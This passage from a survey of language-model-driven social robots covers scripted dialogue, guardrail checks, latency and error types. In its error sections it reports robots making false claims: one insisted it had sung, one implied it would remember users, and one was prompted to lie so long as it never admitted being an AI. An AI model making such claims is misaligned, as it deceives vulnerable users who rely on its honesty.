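| Answer was insufficient | 12 | 23 |

These counts add up to 91, although the paper reports 88 open answers. By the table's figures, the model agreed with the researchers 86 per cent of the time, but a program that always returned YES would have agreed 62 per cent of the time. The model caught only 23 of the 35 insufficient answers (66 per cent), and it accepted "because" as a full answer to "Why do you feel that way?"

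Failing to ask a follow-up question does little harm here, but unnecessary or badly worded follow-ups annoyed some children. Of the 24 follow-ups, 9 drew a fuller answer. Sharma and colleagues classed 4 of the other 15 as out of context. One child said they had worked on "your hair and your lashes", which the robot's design did include, and the system replied that this didn't seem to be about their work. The remaining 11 didn't suit the child's mood. When a child wrote "leave me alone", the system asked another question.

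A more accurate model might have written a kinder reply to that child, but its list of options would still have had none for a refusal. A refusal isn't a sufficient answer, so the model had to return NO, which always led to another question unless the child had reached the limit. A third authored option, "wants to stop", would have let the state machine end the topic. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the children reflected more than they would have with a plain script.

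### Script sections that last several turns

In that design, the model judges one answer to one question. Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024), in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, give the model a whole section of a script at once, because they expect that new instructions at every turn would make conversation unnatural. For example, in the opening section of the script for their text-based therapy agent, the model must greet the patient, ask for their name and answer any questions. The model chooses its own words and may change the order of the tasks or leave them briefly to respond to the patient.

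At each turn, the agent decides whether it has completed the current section of the script. If it has, it selects the next one, following the script's rules. It then writes its reply. The script has eight sections, including an exploration of the patient's problem, three alternative exercises and an ending.

Wasenmüller and colleagues compared a version that assessed completion, selected the next section and wrote the reply in a single model call with one that used a separate call for each task. Each version held 50 conversations with patients simulated by a language model, and a stronger model checked the first two of the four results below.

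| Measure | Single call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sections judged complete that really were | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Section changes that fitted the conversation | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Next sections that the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The very low completion figures depend on how strictly the checking model applied the instructions. For instance, it marked a section incomplete if the agent had not explicitly asked for further questions. The researchers read these cases and found no clear failures, mostly small departures that kept the conversation fluent or addressed something the patient had said. No people took part, so nobody knows whether patients would have missed the omitted steps.

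The separate calls followed the script more closely but produced more awkward transitions between sections. The call that wrote the reply received new instructions from outside and sometimes followed them instead of responding properly to the patient's last remark. In some cases, the agent asked how the patient was doing after the patient had already answered.

More than 80 per cent of the forbidden moves went from the offer of exercises to the ending, when the script allowed only the three exercises. Wasenmüller and colleagues found that the simulated patient had almost always just said that none of the exercises appealed or that they wanted to stop. Constrained decoding would have made every move a permitted one, but by sending those patients into an exercise they had just refused. A better remedy is to add "end the session" to the permitted options.

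### Separate states for emergencies and open questions

Some remarks need a different kind of response. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-based medical assistant that asks about symptoms and suggests which specialist to see. Its state machine has six states: initialisation, information collection, diagnosis and referral, moderation, emergency and free dialogue.

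After each message, separate classifiers check for things like an emergency, a forbidden topic or a question from the patient. Their results determine the next state. The emergency state follows a fixed protocol. In one example, a patient with high blood pressure reports chest pain and vision problems, and the assistant tells them to call an ambulance immediately. The free-dialogue state lets a language model answer questions outside the script. If no transition applies, the program goes to a default state instead of getting stuck.

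In Ruth's medication reminder, the classifier would send "Is that the white one?" to free dialogue and "I've got a pain in my chest" to an emergency state. How useful the emergency state is depends on how reliably the classifier recognizes such remarks.

CLARITY's emergency detector combines word statistics, a list of critical words and a language model's yes-or-no judgement into one score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. On 682 conversations labelled by three doctors, 72 per cent of its alarms were correct, but it detected only 49 per cent of the emergencies. If 70 out of 1,000 conversations were emergencies, the detector would catch about 34 and miss about 36. With its false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it would also raise about 19 false alarms.

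Shaposhnikov and colleagues chose this threshold deliberately, because every alarm goes to an on-call doctor and may send an ambulance. They estimate that catching more emergencies would double the number of alarms. As a backup, all users see a questionnaire about warning signs, but the paper doesn't report how many missed emergencies it catches. A home robot could use a lower threshold if it first responded to an alarm with a scripted question such as "Are you having chest pain now?", because a false alarm would then take only a few seconds of Ruth's time.

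In a two-month pilot, people held 55,856 conversations with CLARITY, and 54.7 per cent ended with a possible diagnosis and a referral. On a separate set of 360 test chats, CLARITY's first choice of specialist matched an expert's 77 per cent of the time. The pilot shows that the design can handle many users, but the researchers did not follow patients' health afterwards, so it provides no evidence that the missed emergencies were harmless.

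### Known commands first, then the model

ARMAR-7, a humanoid from Karlsruhe that Birr and colleagues describe, tries its grammar before it calls a language model, because the grammar is faster and more predictable.

Before either stage, an attention manager determines whether the robot should be listening. Saying the robot's name activates it, and further speech keeps it active. It becomes inactive after a timeout or when it starts speaking. If what the person says matches no known command, the model chooses from the robot's set of skills, which includes movements, spoken answers and clarifying questions. The model receives the result of each command before choosing the next one.

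The list also has options for speech that makes no sense and speech that is clearly meant for someone else. Microphones across a room pick up both, and without these options the model kept asking people to clarify remarks that needed no reply. These options are separate from "unclear", which makes the robot ask another question. If the robot hears "Bring me the gun" from Ruth's television, it should stay silent, but these options can't help because the sentence fits the grammar's pattern for fetching things and never reaches the model. The attention manager would have to block it, and it currently uses only sound, not where a person is looking.

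A model limited to known skills can still get the details wrong. When asked to fetch an object, it can choose the right skill but name the wrong object. It is reasonable to expect benefits in speed and reliability, but Birr and colleagues report no evaluation.

### When the model alone keeps the flow

*A Storytelling Robot for People with Dementia* (Sutac, 2025) describes a prototype from Delft designed to help a person with dementia and a relative make up a story together. The session has five phases: introduction, setup, story selection, storytelling and wrap-up. Each phase has its own prompt for Google's language model Gemma 3. The program moves to the next phase when the model's reply contains a trigger phrase such as "a story together".

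Sutac tested the system in six sessions. Each had two simulated users, a man named John with one of three types of dementia and either his wife or his grandson. All six sessions produced a story, and the robot usually responded warmly when John lost track, but the phases often went wrong.

- In one session, the robot said goodbye without the phrase that ends the wrap-up phase, then introduced itself again.
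- In another, it began the story during setup, and changed phase only after the simulated users corrected it.
- In a third, it used "a story together" in an ordinary sentence and skipped story selection entirely.
- Elsewhere, it asked for the first person's name four times, although the grandson had answered each time.

The trigger phrase is both something the user hears and a command to the program. The model can therefore give a sensible reply that omits the command, or give the command by accident. Sutac proposes longer, more specific phrases, which would reduce accidental changes but might make the model more likely to leave out the exact wording.

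Authored code made mistakes too. The program took the last number it heard as the number of people present. The wife said there were two, John added that he was 80, and the robot announced, "Great! There are 80 of you." A constrained decision with options from one to six would have ruled out 80, though the model could still have chosen the wrong number.

A separate record of the current phase would remove the double job. *Introducing M* (Antony, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching example in which a tracker stores the phase and task progress, while a language model writes the robot's words and selects its expressions and gestures. The paper does not evaluate how well this controls the conversation. For the storytelling robot, the program could ask the model after each turn to return "stay" or "move on", without the user hearing the choice. Authored code could keep the conversation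 in setup until it had stored everyone's name, and switch to a screen with buttons after three failed attempts.

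## Checking generated replies before the robot speaks

A list of permitted options no longer helps once a model writes sentences the user will hear. Designers can still check them, either long before the conversation or in the second or two before the robot speaks. During the conversation, a program has to do most of the checking because people can't reliably judge every reply that quickly.

### Approving lines in advance

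*Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction* (Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Bookworm, a project to encourage reading in primary schools. A NAO robot called Leo talked with 100 children aged 9 to 11, once a week for four weeks. Each child had a different book, so the conversations needed over 1,000 personalised lines.

1. Designers wrote a fixed script with greetings, reading tips and blanks for talk about the book.
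2. Before the sessions, a language model filled the blanks, using the child's interests and brief information about the book.
3. A second prompt scored each line on appropriateness, clarity, accuracy, relevance, likely engagement and how well it encouraged reflection.
4. Human moderators approved, edited or regenerated the lines.
5. During the sessions, a rule-based program delivered the approved lines.

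For a child who liked pirates and was reading *Peter Pan*, the model wrote a joke about pirates speaking "Arrrr-chaic English". The validator gave the joke a low score because it was too complex for the age group, and a moderator had the model write another.

This method still produces lines that suit the individual child and rarely repeat, but it can no longer respond to unexpected answers. In a sample dialogue, Leo asks where the child would fly first, and the child wants to look for treasure in a jungle. Leo praises "a perfect adventurer's choice" and continues, "Speaking of treasure". Both lines existed before the child spoke, and they would have made little sense if the child had wanted to fly to their grandmother's house.

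Human moderators also did not review every approved line thoroughly, because they concentrated on low-scoring lines and only glanced at the rest. The validator used the same criteria as the prompt that produced the lines, and the project did not require moderators to know all 100 books. A plausible but false statement about a plot could therefore have scored well and passed review, and the child reading the book might have been the first to notice the error.

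In their preliminary results, Malnatsky and colleagues report that children found the conversations interesting and felt that Leo knew them. They do not report how many lines the moderators rejected, and they had no comparison group.

### An observer for small talk

*A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) describes a system that checks each reply during the conversation. One instance of a language model, the base model, writes a reply. Small programs then measure features of the reply, and rules compare those features with limits. A second instance, the observer, turns any violations into written feedback for the base model.

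Each rule has a tolerance, which the researchers call its rigidity. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give an example in which a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50. The shortfall is

$$\delta = \tau - e$$

where $\tau$ is the required score and $e$ is the reply's score. The program accepts the reply if $\delta$ is no greater than the tolerance $\epsilon$. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29 and fails in both cases.

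After a small violation, the robot says the reply anyway, and the base model receives advice for its next turn, such as to be briefer (implicit feedback). After a serious violation, the base model has to write a new reply, up to three times (forced feedback).

For small talk, the rules covered the reply's length, tone and specificity, how well it stayed on the subject, and whether it sounded like an offer of help. The researchers chose repeated checks over a better opening prompt because, in an earlier test, replies grew longer and more specific as conversations continued.

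The three volunteers from that test held 50 typed conversations with the new system. Of its 250 replies, 106 (42.4 per cent) triggered implicit feedback and 14 (5.6 per cent) triggered forced feedback, which led to 23 rewrites. The system's replies were shorter, more positive, less specific and more coherent than those of the base model alone. The rules enforce these qualities, so the result shows that the feedback worked, but not that the rules were the right ones.

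A test with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, gives some independent evidence. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 45 had three conversations with the base model and three with the observer version. Twenty-one complained about the base model's replies, often because they were long-winded or too eager to help, while 23 praised the observer version's replies as relevant, natural or human-like. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a companion paper, 100 people online watched videos of five of these participants. On ten-point scales, they rated the observer version 1.50 points higher for naturalness and 1.84 higher for resembling casual chat.

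Making small talk pleasant is much easier than keeping someone safe. To save time, the program used forced feedback sparingly and partly at random, so it could let through a reply that badly broke a rule. None of the rules tested whether a reply was true. "Your tablet can wait until tomorrow" could pass them all, even if it was false, because it is short, calm and on the subject.

Ramnauth and colleagues (2026) propose stricter rules for harmful content and a library of fallback lines or actions to use when no reply passes. They acknowledge that the framework can't give absolute guarantees, because a program can enforce a rule only as well as it can measure the relevant feature.

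Sometimes the safest choice is for the robot to stay silent. *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) describes a home robot that used a camera to count people and a sound classifier to distinguish live conversation from television. If several people seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the planned practice session. The paper reports that users enjoyed a week of training with the robot and became better at starting conversations, but it doesn't separate the effect of these checks from that of the whole training programme.

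### StretchBot's verifier

*StretchBot* (Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking stage to an exercise script. A robotic arm leads people through raising their arms, touching their toes and leaning to each side. A camera checks each pose, and the person has to hold it for five seconds. This sequence is the fixed part of the session.

The adaptive part begins when the user says something. The program collects the remark, the state of the exercise and any objects nearby, and looks up related facts in a knowledge graph, a store of linked statements such as "a banana is relevant when someone is tired". A language model then returns a sentence and an action, which can be moving to the next exercise, pointing to an object or stopping the routine. A second model, the verifier, checks the output's format, tone and coherence before the robot acts on it.

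Three adults tried a scripted and an adaptive version in random order, for 8 to 10 minutes each, and rated both from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Scripted | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Comfort | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Adaptability | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Trust | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Naturalness | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Relevance of suggested objects | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Two participants preferred the scripted version, which they found smoother and less demanding. The third preferred the adaptive version because it felt more personal. With three people, the differences in comfort and naturalness each amount to one point on one person's questionnaire. The last row is also hard to interpret because the questionnaire marked the question about objects as not applicable to the scripted version.

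Replies in the adaptive version sometimes took roughly 3 to 10 seconds. Participants typed their remarks, so a spoken version would also have to wait for the person to finish speaking and for speech recognition. Vogelgesang and colleagues think the verifier contributed to the delay and the less natural flow, but they did not test the adaptive version without it.

Most of the verifier's edits were light: it corrected an action label, repaired the format or adjusted the tone. Constrained decoding could have guaranteed valid labels without a second model call, leaving the verifier to check only the sentence. The verifier also wasn't a reliable safeguard against injury. The knowledge graph links pain to stopping the exercise, but the program passes this link to the model as background information, which doesn't guarantee that the reply will follow it. The researchers recommend fixed rules for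 safety-critical constraints. On Ruth's robot, such a rule would always stop the stretches after a report of pain, whatever either model generated.

### What a check changes over a month

The following calculation is illustrative, and its rates are invented. Suppose Ruth hears 20 generated replies a day, or 600 a month, and 0.5 per cent of them are unsuitable. She will hear about three unsuitable replies a month on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

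$$1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 0.95$$

Now add a check that catches 90 per cent of unsuitable replies. Only 0.05 per cent of replies are then both unsuitable and missed, so the chance of at least one in a month falls to

$$1 - 0.9995^{600} \approx 0.26$$

The check also blocks some good replies. If it blocks 2 per cent of them, Ruth hears a fallback line in place of about twelve good replies each month. It correctly blocks about three bad ones in the same month, so around four out of five fallback lines replace a good reply.

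| Design | Unsuitable replies heard per month | Chance of at least one | Good replies blocked per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3 | 95% | 0 |
| One check | 0.3 | 26% | 12 |
| Two independent checks | 0.03 | 3% | 24 |

The bottom row is optimistic, because two checks are rarely independent. If the same model performs both with similar instructions, they will probably miss many of the same replies. A rule written by a nurse and a judgement by a model are more likely to miss different replies.

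For a care provider with 100 robots used as much as Ruth's, a 26 per cent risk per person would mean about 30 unsuitable replies a month, even with the single check.

The program can use fewer fallback lines by requesting another reply first. With these rates, it blocks about 2.4 per cent of replies. If the second reply is independent of the first, both are blocked about 0.06 per cent of the time, so Ruth would hear a fallback line about once every three months. But the second reply may be blocked for the same reason as the first. Ramnauth and colleagues note that filters can block harmless language when their categories are too coarse. If a filter reacts to words about death, it may block every kind reply when Ruth talks about her late husband, and she would hear "Let's carry on with the exercises" instead.

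Authors should write fallback lines for particular situations. After a personal story, the robot could say, "Thank you for telling me about that." After a question about medicine, it could say, "I can't answer that safely. Please ask your nurse." Using a single line for both would either dismiss the question or sound cold after the story.

### How long a check takes

A check adds to latency because it can't approve a complete reply until the model has written it. If the program writes and checks each attempt in turn, the delay is

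$$L = t_{\text{listen}} + (1+r)(t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{check}}) + t_{\text{voice}}$$

where $r$ is the number of rewrites, $t_{\text{listen}}$ covers the silence and speech recognition, and $t_{\text{voice}}$ is the time before synthesised speech begins. Suppose listening takes 1 second, writing 1 second, checking 0.5 seconds and synthesis 0.3 seconds.

| Case | Delay before the reply |
|---|---|
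| No check | 2.3 seconds |
| Check, no rewrite | 2.8 seconds |
| One rewrite | 4.3 seconds |
| Two rewrites | 5.8 seconds |
| Three rewrites | 7.3 seconds |

A long silence can change what a reply seems to mean. According to research reviewed in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people may take a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response. If Ruth asks, "Did I do well today?", a robot that delays its praise by rewriting it twice may seem to have answered no before it speaks.

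The effect of a delay also depends on the reply that follows it. In the Jibo study, all five people who commented on the base version's delay used negative words such as "awkward", while all six who commented on the observer version's delay used positive words such as "thoughtful". The observer version's better replies may have made its pauses seem deliberate. Ramnauth and colleagues also describe a robot that helps upset schoolchildren calm down. They warn that in this setting, a suitable reply can seem dismissive and make matters worse if it comes late, and they recommend including delay among the criteria for an acceptable reply.

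Some checks can run without making the user wait longer. While the model is still writing, a program can test the user's remark for signs of an emergency. It can also check the reply one sentence at a time, as the system in *SentGuard* (2026) does. The robot could then say the first sentence while the program checks the second. However, if the first sentence is "You can skip the evening tablet" and the second adds "only if your doctor agrees", the program may need both sentences to judge either one properly. Checking the whole reply first avoids this problem but loses the time saved by streaming.

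### Fillers and stored audio

If a fallback line is stored as audio, as GRACE's scripted lines are, a program can play it immediately when no reply has passed the checks by a set deadline. A tighter deadline means more fallback lines. If 3 per cent of 600 monthly replies miss it, Ruth hears 18 more fallback lines a month.

A filler is a short phrase or gesture that the robot uses during the wait, without shortening it. At an ordinary speaking rate, "Let me think about that" lasts about two seconds. In the case with one rewrite, the robot could start the phrase 1 second into the wait and finish it at 3 seconds, which would leave 1.3 seconds of silence before the reply.

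Earlier studies have found mixed results for fillers. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reviews research in which people preferred spoken fillers to an equally long silence, and a study in which fillers made voice assistants seem less intelligent. In a study that used an on-screen character, gestures reduced the perceived delay more than spoken fillers did. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* cites evidence that more elaborate fillers can reduce the effects of delay without lowering perceived intelligence.

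*Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026) goes beyond stock fillers with an opening phrase generated to fit the context. Such a phrase may sound more attentive, but it also needs checking, because "Oh, how lovely!" would be cruel after news of a death. A nod or a neutral stored phrase is safer while the program is still checking the reply.

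### When a correct reply comes too late

Suppose Ruth's robot asks whether her knee hurts, and she says, "No." The model writes a suitable reply, but the check takes several seconds. Ruth fills the silence with "Well, a bit on the stairs", just as the robot says, "Good, then we'll do the standing stretches." The reply is now wrong because the program checked it against a transcript that ended with her "No."

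The robot may also miss her correction. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* describes a system that turns off the microphone while the robot speaks, because Pepper cannot remove its own voice from the recording. Users can tap the screen to interrupt, but someone in the middle of a stretch may be unable to reach it.

A program can avoid some of these collisions by labelling each reply with the remark it answers. If the user speaks again before the reply starts, the program discards the reply and sends both remarks to the model. The user then waits longer, and each further remark during the wait could delay the answer again. If the robot says a brief filler, the user knows a reply is coming and is less likely to speak again.

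Designers should not make up for the half-second a check takes by shortening the silence that ends the user's turn, because Ruth needs that time to finish her sentence. *People Making Conversation* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT Realtime, a model that takes in and produces speech, with silence limits of 300 and 500 milliseconds, but older adults often need much longer. *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026) reports that their slower speech often led to interruptions and misunderstandings in systems designed for typical users.

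### Speech without a text stage

Speech-to-speech models such as GPT Realtime skip the text stage between recognition and synthesis, so a program has less chance to check the words before the robot says them.

*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design that turns sound into audio tokens, which a language model can predict in the same way as text. The model Moshi uses 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, so ten seconds of speech takes 1,000 tokens. A filter that looks for dangerous phrases can't read these tokens as words.

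Moshi also produces text that guides the sound, either at the same time or slightly ahead of it. A program could check this text, but it would have to delay the sound until it had enough text to judge. Waiting for a whole reply would lose much of the time saved.

Alternatively, the robot can start speaking before the check finishes and stop if the check finds a problem. At 150 words a minute, a check that runs one second behind lets through two or three words. That may be harmless at the start of a long story, but two or three words are enough to give a complete wrong instruction, such as "Take two tablets."

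Checking only the transcript can also miss problems in the sound itself. *AudioGuard* (2026) lists risks including imitation of a real person's voice and harmful non-speech sounds. It also warns that the large audio models often used as judges can be costly and unreliable. A reviewer might approve the words "You'll be fine" without knowing that the assistive robot will say them in an impatient voice.

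Lu and colleagues describe a return in late 2025 to modular designs, in which a component outside the language model manages turn-taking, instead of one model controlling the whole conversation. Such a component could also hold a reply until a check has finished, but the check would still delay the reply.

The study by Fu and colleagues gives an early indication of what users think of speech-to-speech models. Eleven students each spent about 15 minutes doing a gratitude exercise with Blossom, a soft tabletop robot that used GPT-4o-realtime. On average, they rated the naturalness of turn-taking at 5.45 out of 7 and the adaptiveness of the replies at 5.82. However, they held down a mouse button to speak and released it when they finished, so the system didn't have to detect when a turn had ended. The study also didn't compare Blossom with a robot that used separate models.

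The researchers had worried about false or inappropriate replies but saw none. This is weak evidence that such replies are rare. If each student heard 20 replies, an assumed figure, the study covered 220 replies. At the 0.5 per cent rate used for Ruth, the chance of seeing no unsuitable replies would be $0.995^{220}$, or about 33 per cent. A robot with that rate would still say about three unsuitable things to Ruth in a month.

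## What goes wrong when the model words the reply

The 0.5 per cent rate used for Ruth was invented. Researchers who check real transcripts turn by turn find far more errors, although most are tedious or confusing and few are dangerous. In *Ain't Misbehavin'* (Wang, Reisert and colleagues, 2024), 12 volunteers chatted with Haru, a tabletop robot whose replies came from Meta's open model Llama-2-70B. The language model made an error in 68 of the 396 turns (17 per cent). Sixteen of those replies were too long. Most of the other errors, and most of those in similar studies, fit into seven kinds.

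| Kind of error | What the robot does | Can a script cause it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or repetitive reply | Says something that doesn't fit the conversation, contradicts it or repeats an earlier line | Yes |
| Invented fact | Presents something false as fact (a hallucination) | Only if an author writes it |
| Outdated information | Ignores what has changed since the model's training | Yes, if nobody updates the lines |
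| Interruption | Starts speaking before the person has finished | Yes |
| Break of character | Departs from the identity its designers chose | Rarely |
| Unfit advice | Gives advice that suits many people but not this one, or not now | Yes |
| Offensive or harmful content | Insults, discriminates or says something that could lead to injury | Yes, but reviewers can remove it beforehand |

### Errors that start with the microphone

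The most detailed counts come from Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025), in *Between reality and delusion*. They invited 34 Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86 to talk about anything they liked with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. GPT-3.5 wrote almost everything the robot said, apart from the greeting, the farewell and requests to repeat. Six people spoke with it in English in autumn 2022. The team then revised the system and tested it in Swedish with the other 28 in March 2023.

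| Average per conversation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9.2 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Interruptions by the robot | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| Disruptions from misheard speech | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Empty replies from the model | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Identical replies | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| Invented or outdated statements | None reported | 0.6 |

These figures depend on one researcher's judgement. A second person coded the disruptions, but the two agreed poorly (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The large drops are probably real, but the exact numbers are uncertain.

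Interruptions had three causes. In the first study, the robot treated 1.2 seconds of silence as the end of a turn. One man said "Hmm" while he thought about what he liked, and the robot stopped listening before he got to "sports". A scripted robot with the same rule would have cut him off too. The second cause was the language model, which took two to three seconds to write a reply. People talked during the wait, and the robot recorded none of it. A scripted robot with stored audio mostly avoids this problem. The third cause was a 30-second limit on each answer, which some people exceeded. A scripted robot could have the same limit.

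For the second study, the team raised the silence limit to 1.8 seconds. They also added a red light that came on when the robot stopped listening, and made the robot look away while it waited for the model. Interruptions still occurred in 24 of the 28 conversations.

*Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction* (2025) reports a similar improvement from Ghent University, where a team combined ChatGPT 3.5 with the humanoid Pepper and tested it with 43 adults aged 25 to 35, then with seven people aged 73 to 88, mostly in their own homes. The interruption rate was over 40 per cent with the younger group. With the older group, the team set the silence limit for each person, typically at about 1.8 seconds, and the rate was 13.1 per cent.

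A misheard word can also lead to a strange reply. A woman told the robot Furhat that she read a lot and liked picking berries, but the speech recogniser returned something about "locks". The robot asked her twice what a lock was, then misheard her again. Eventually she asked whether it wanted her to explain how to pick berries.

The Haru transcripts don't support the idea that speech recognition causes most bad replies, although such cases suggest it. Wang and colleagues recorded recognition errors and model errors separately.

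| Speech recognition | Turns | Turns with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 295 | 51 (17%) |
| Wrong words | 94 | 12 (13%) |
| Nothing captured | 7 | 5 (71%) |

Haru's model made errors about as often when the transcript was right as when it was wrong. It could often guess what the person meant from a wrong transcript, or at least stay on topic. Guessing is riskier in Ruth's memory exercise than in Haru's casual chats, where many friendly replies are acceptable.

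Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the effect of speech more directly. Each of their 32 participants used GPT-3.5 by typing, by talking to a Pepper robot hidden behind a screen, and by talking to a Pepper they could see. The researchers counted interruptions, transcription errors and hallucinations together as failures. The hidden robot had the most failures and the text version the fewest. Since the same model wrote all the replies, the differences must come largely from speech and timing. Participants said they could tell when the visible robot had finished because it lowered its arms or tilted its head.

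### Anxiety about a robot that seems clever

Each participant in that experiment did one of four kinds of task. In one, they took turns with the model to make up a story. Four people said the robot's presence made them uncomfortable, because it kept looking at them while they were thinking and they felt they had to answer at once. One said they had thought more when typing, and gave the robot "more random stuff".

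The robot's fluent replies contributed to the pressure, even though it hadn't said anything wrong. One participant thought the robot was so smart that it might remember what they said. The same gaze was welcome in another task, where the robot taught people to make a drink, and one participant concentrated harder to impress it. So a designer might have the robot look at Ruth while she stretches but look away while she tries to remember her shopping list.

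Kim and colleagues had no scripted robot for comparison, so they can't show how much of the anxiety came from the language model. A scripted robot that stares at people might also make them feel rushed.

### Loops, illogical replies and invented answers

Most of the repetition occurred in a few conversations. In the first Furhat study, the robot told one man twelve times in a row that it loved swimming in the sea too and asked what he liked best about it. It did this whatever he answered, until a researcher restarted it. It then took him through the same six questions twice, in the same order and wording. His conversation contained 47 of the roughly 72 repeats in the study. In the second study, one conversation contained 14 of about 21 repeats. That person was talking about UFOs, and the robot kept asking in the same words why they thought as they did. Because most people heard few repeats,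 an average understates how bad the worst conversations were.

A loop can sustain itself because the program adds each reply to the conversation history, and a model becomes more likely to write a sentence that already appears there several times. A setting called the frequency penalty counteracts this by lowering a token's score each time it appears. Irfan and colleagues left this setting alone to see whether their other changes would be enough. A high penalty could cause trouble in an exercise session, where the robot has to keep using words such as "left" and "arm". A simpler way to catch exact repeats is for the program to compare each reply with the previous ones before the robot speaks.

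Other replies were illogical. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a participant asked Pepper what to pack for a ski trip, and it suggested a sand baking tray to ski on. In other conversations, the model changed its recommendations several times or argued both for and against the same item. One participant described the agent as "knowing the facts but not knowing that it doesn't make sense".

In 12 of the 396 turns, Haru's model wrote the person's answer as well as the robot's line. The most likely text after a robot's question is an answer. Programs usually prevent this by cutting the text off where the next speaker begins, but the cut can fail if the model leaves out the speaker's name. If Ruth's robot asked about her knee and then added "It's fine today", the program might save those words in the history, and the model would treat them as hers in later turns.

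Wang and colleagues consider four kinds of error serious enough to derail a conversation: repeating the previous line, inventing facts, answering for the human and violating ethical norms. They report 11 such turns in the text, but the figures in their table add up to 44, or 11 per cent of all turns, so the text probably omits a percentage sign. At that rate, a conversation of 11 exchanges would average about one serious error.

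Some replies are coherent but leave the person with nothing to say. In five of the 28 conversations in the second Furhat study, lines such as "That is good to know" stopped the conversation. In seven, the robot tried to say goodbye before the seven minutes were up. A script with a fixed number of turns can also end too early, but its author chooses where it ends.

### Invented and outdated facts

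In 11 of those 28 conversations, the robot invented facts or gave outdated information, up to three times per conversation. It made up details about a restaurant, a bus timetable and a television series. One participant knew when the series had been made but began to doubt it after the robot gave a different date.

The first Furhat study had no such errors because nobody asked for information. Its six participants mostly talked about hobbies. In the second study, about a fifth of the topics involved a request, such as for a recipe or advice on a rug. A trial limited to small talk can therefore make a robot look more truthful than it would be at home. In *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024), older adults said they wanted this kind of help before they had tried a companion robot. They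 wanted it to report the weather and news each morning, remind them of appointments and settle factual disagreements during games.

The program gave GPT-3.5 the date, the time and the location, Stockholm, but no forecast, so the model could not report the actual weather. During a snowstorm, the robot said the weather was sunny. A scripted line about the weather would have the same problem unless the program filled in a current forecast. The model's film recommendations were also out of date because its training data ended in June 2021, almost two years before the study.

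Robots also made false claims about themselves. A participant asked Furhat to sing, and it read out the lyrics of an English song in a Swedish accent. When the participant objected, the robot insisted that it had sung. The model had only the text it had produced and no information about how the voice sounded. Pepper also recited lyrics when one of the older adults in Ghent asked for a song. Listing the robot's real abilities in the prompt would help, as would scripting a reply for requests it can't carry out.

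False claims about memory can be more hurtful. In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, students talked about their worries with Blossom, a small robot that used GPT-3.5. It sometimes said "Let's talk about this next time", although the program saved nothing between sessions. Some students came to believe it remembered them. If Ruth told a robot like this about her husband's death, she might expect it to remember the next day, but it would ask about him as if he were alive.

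### Breaks of character

Some of the younger adults in Ghent noticed that Pepper occasionally dropped its friendly manner and said "I am an AI" or "I do not have feelings". The team then added a short reminder of the robot's character to every request. They also told the model that it could lie, as long as it never said it was an AI. They report that this stopped the disclosures but give no counts.

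The paper calls these disclosures hallucinations, but "I am an AI" is true and counts as an error only because the designers wanted to keep up an illusion. Irfan and colleagues avoided the same disclaimers by choosing an older model over the one behind ChatGPT, though their prompt described Furhat as a robot. A more honest way to keep a character consistent is to make being a robot part of it. Ruth's robot could say, "I've never tasted a tomato, but I'd like to hear how you kept the slugs off," which would not conflict with a later admission that it is a machine.

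The model can also contradict the character described in its prompt. Haru's prompt described a fear of magnets, but the model discussed magnets enthusiastically. In the first Furhat study, the program saved what the robot said about itself and used it with the next person. Because the robot tended to claim that it shared people's tastes, these saved statements brought topics from one participant's conversation into another's. Three of the six participants had concerns about privacy, and the team removed this feature before the second study.

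### Advice that doesn't suit the person

The study with Blossom is the best test of a robot coach with model-generated replies in a sensitive setting. Thirty-eight university students did exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy over 15 days, with sessions required on the first eight days. Fourteen used the robot, 12 used a text chatbot with the same model, and 12 filled in worksheets. Everyone typed their answers, so speech recognition caused none of the errors.

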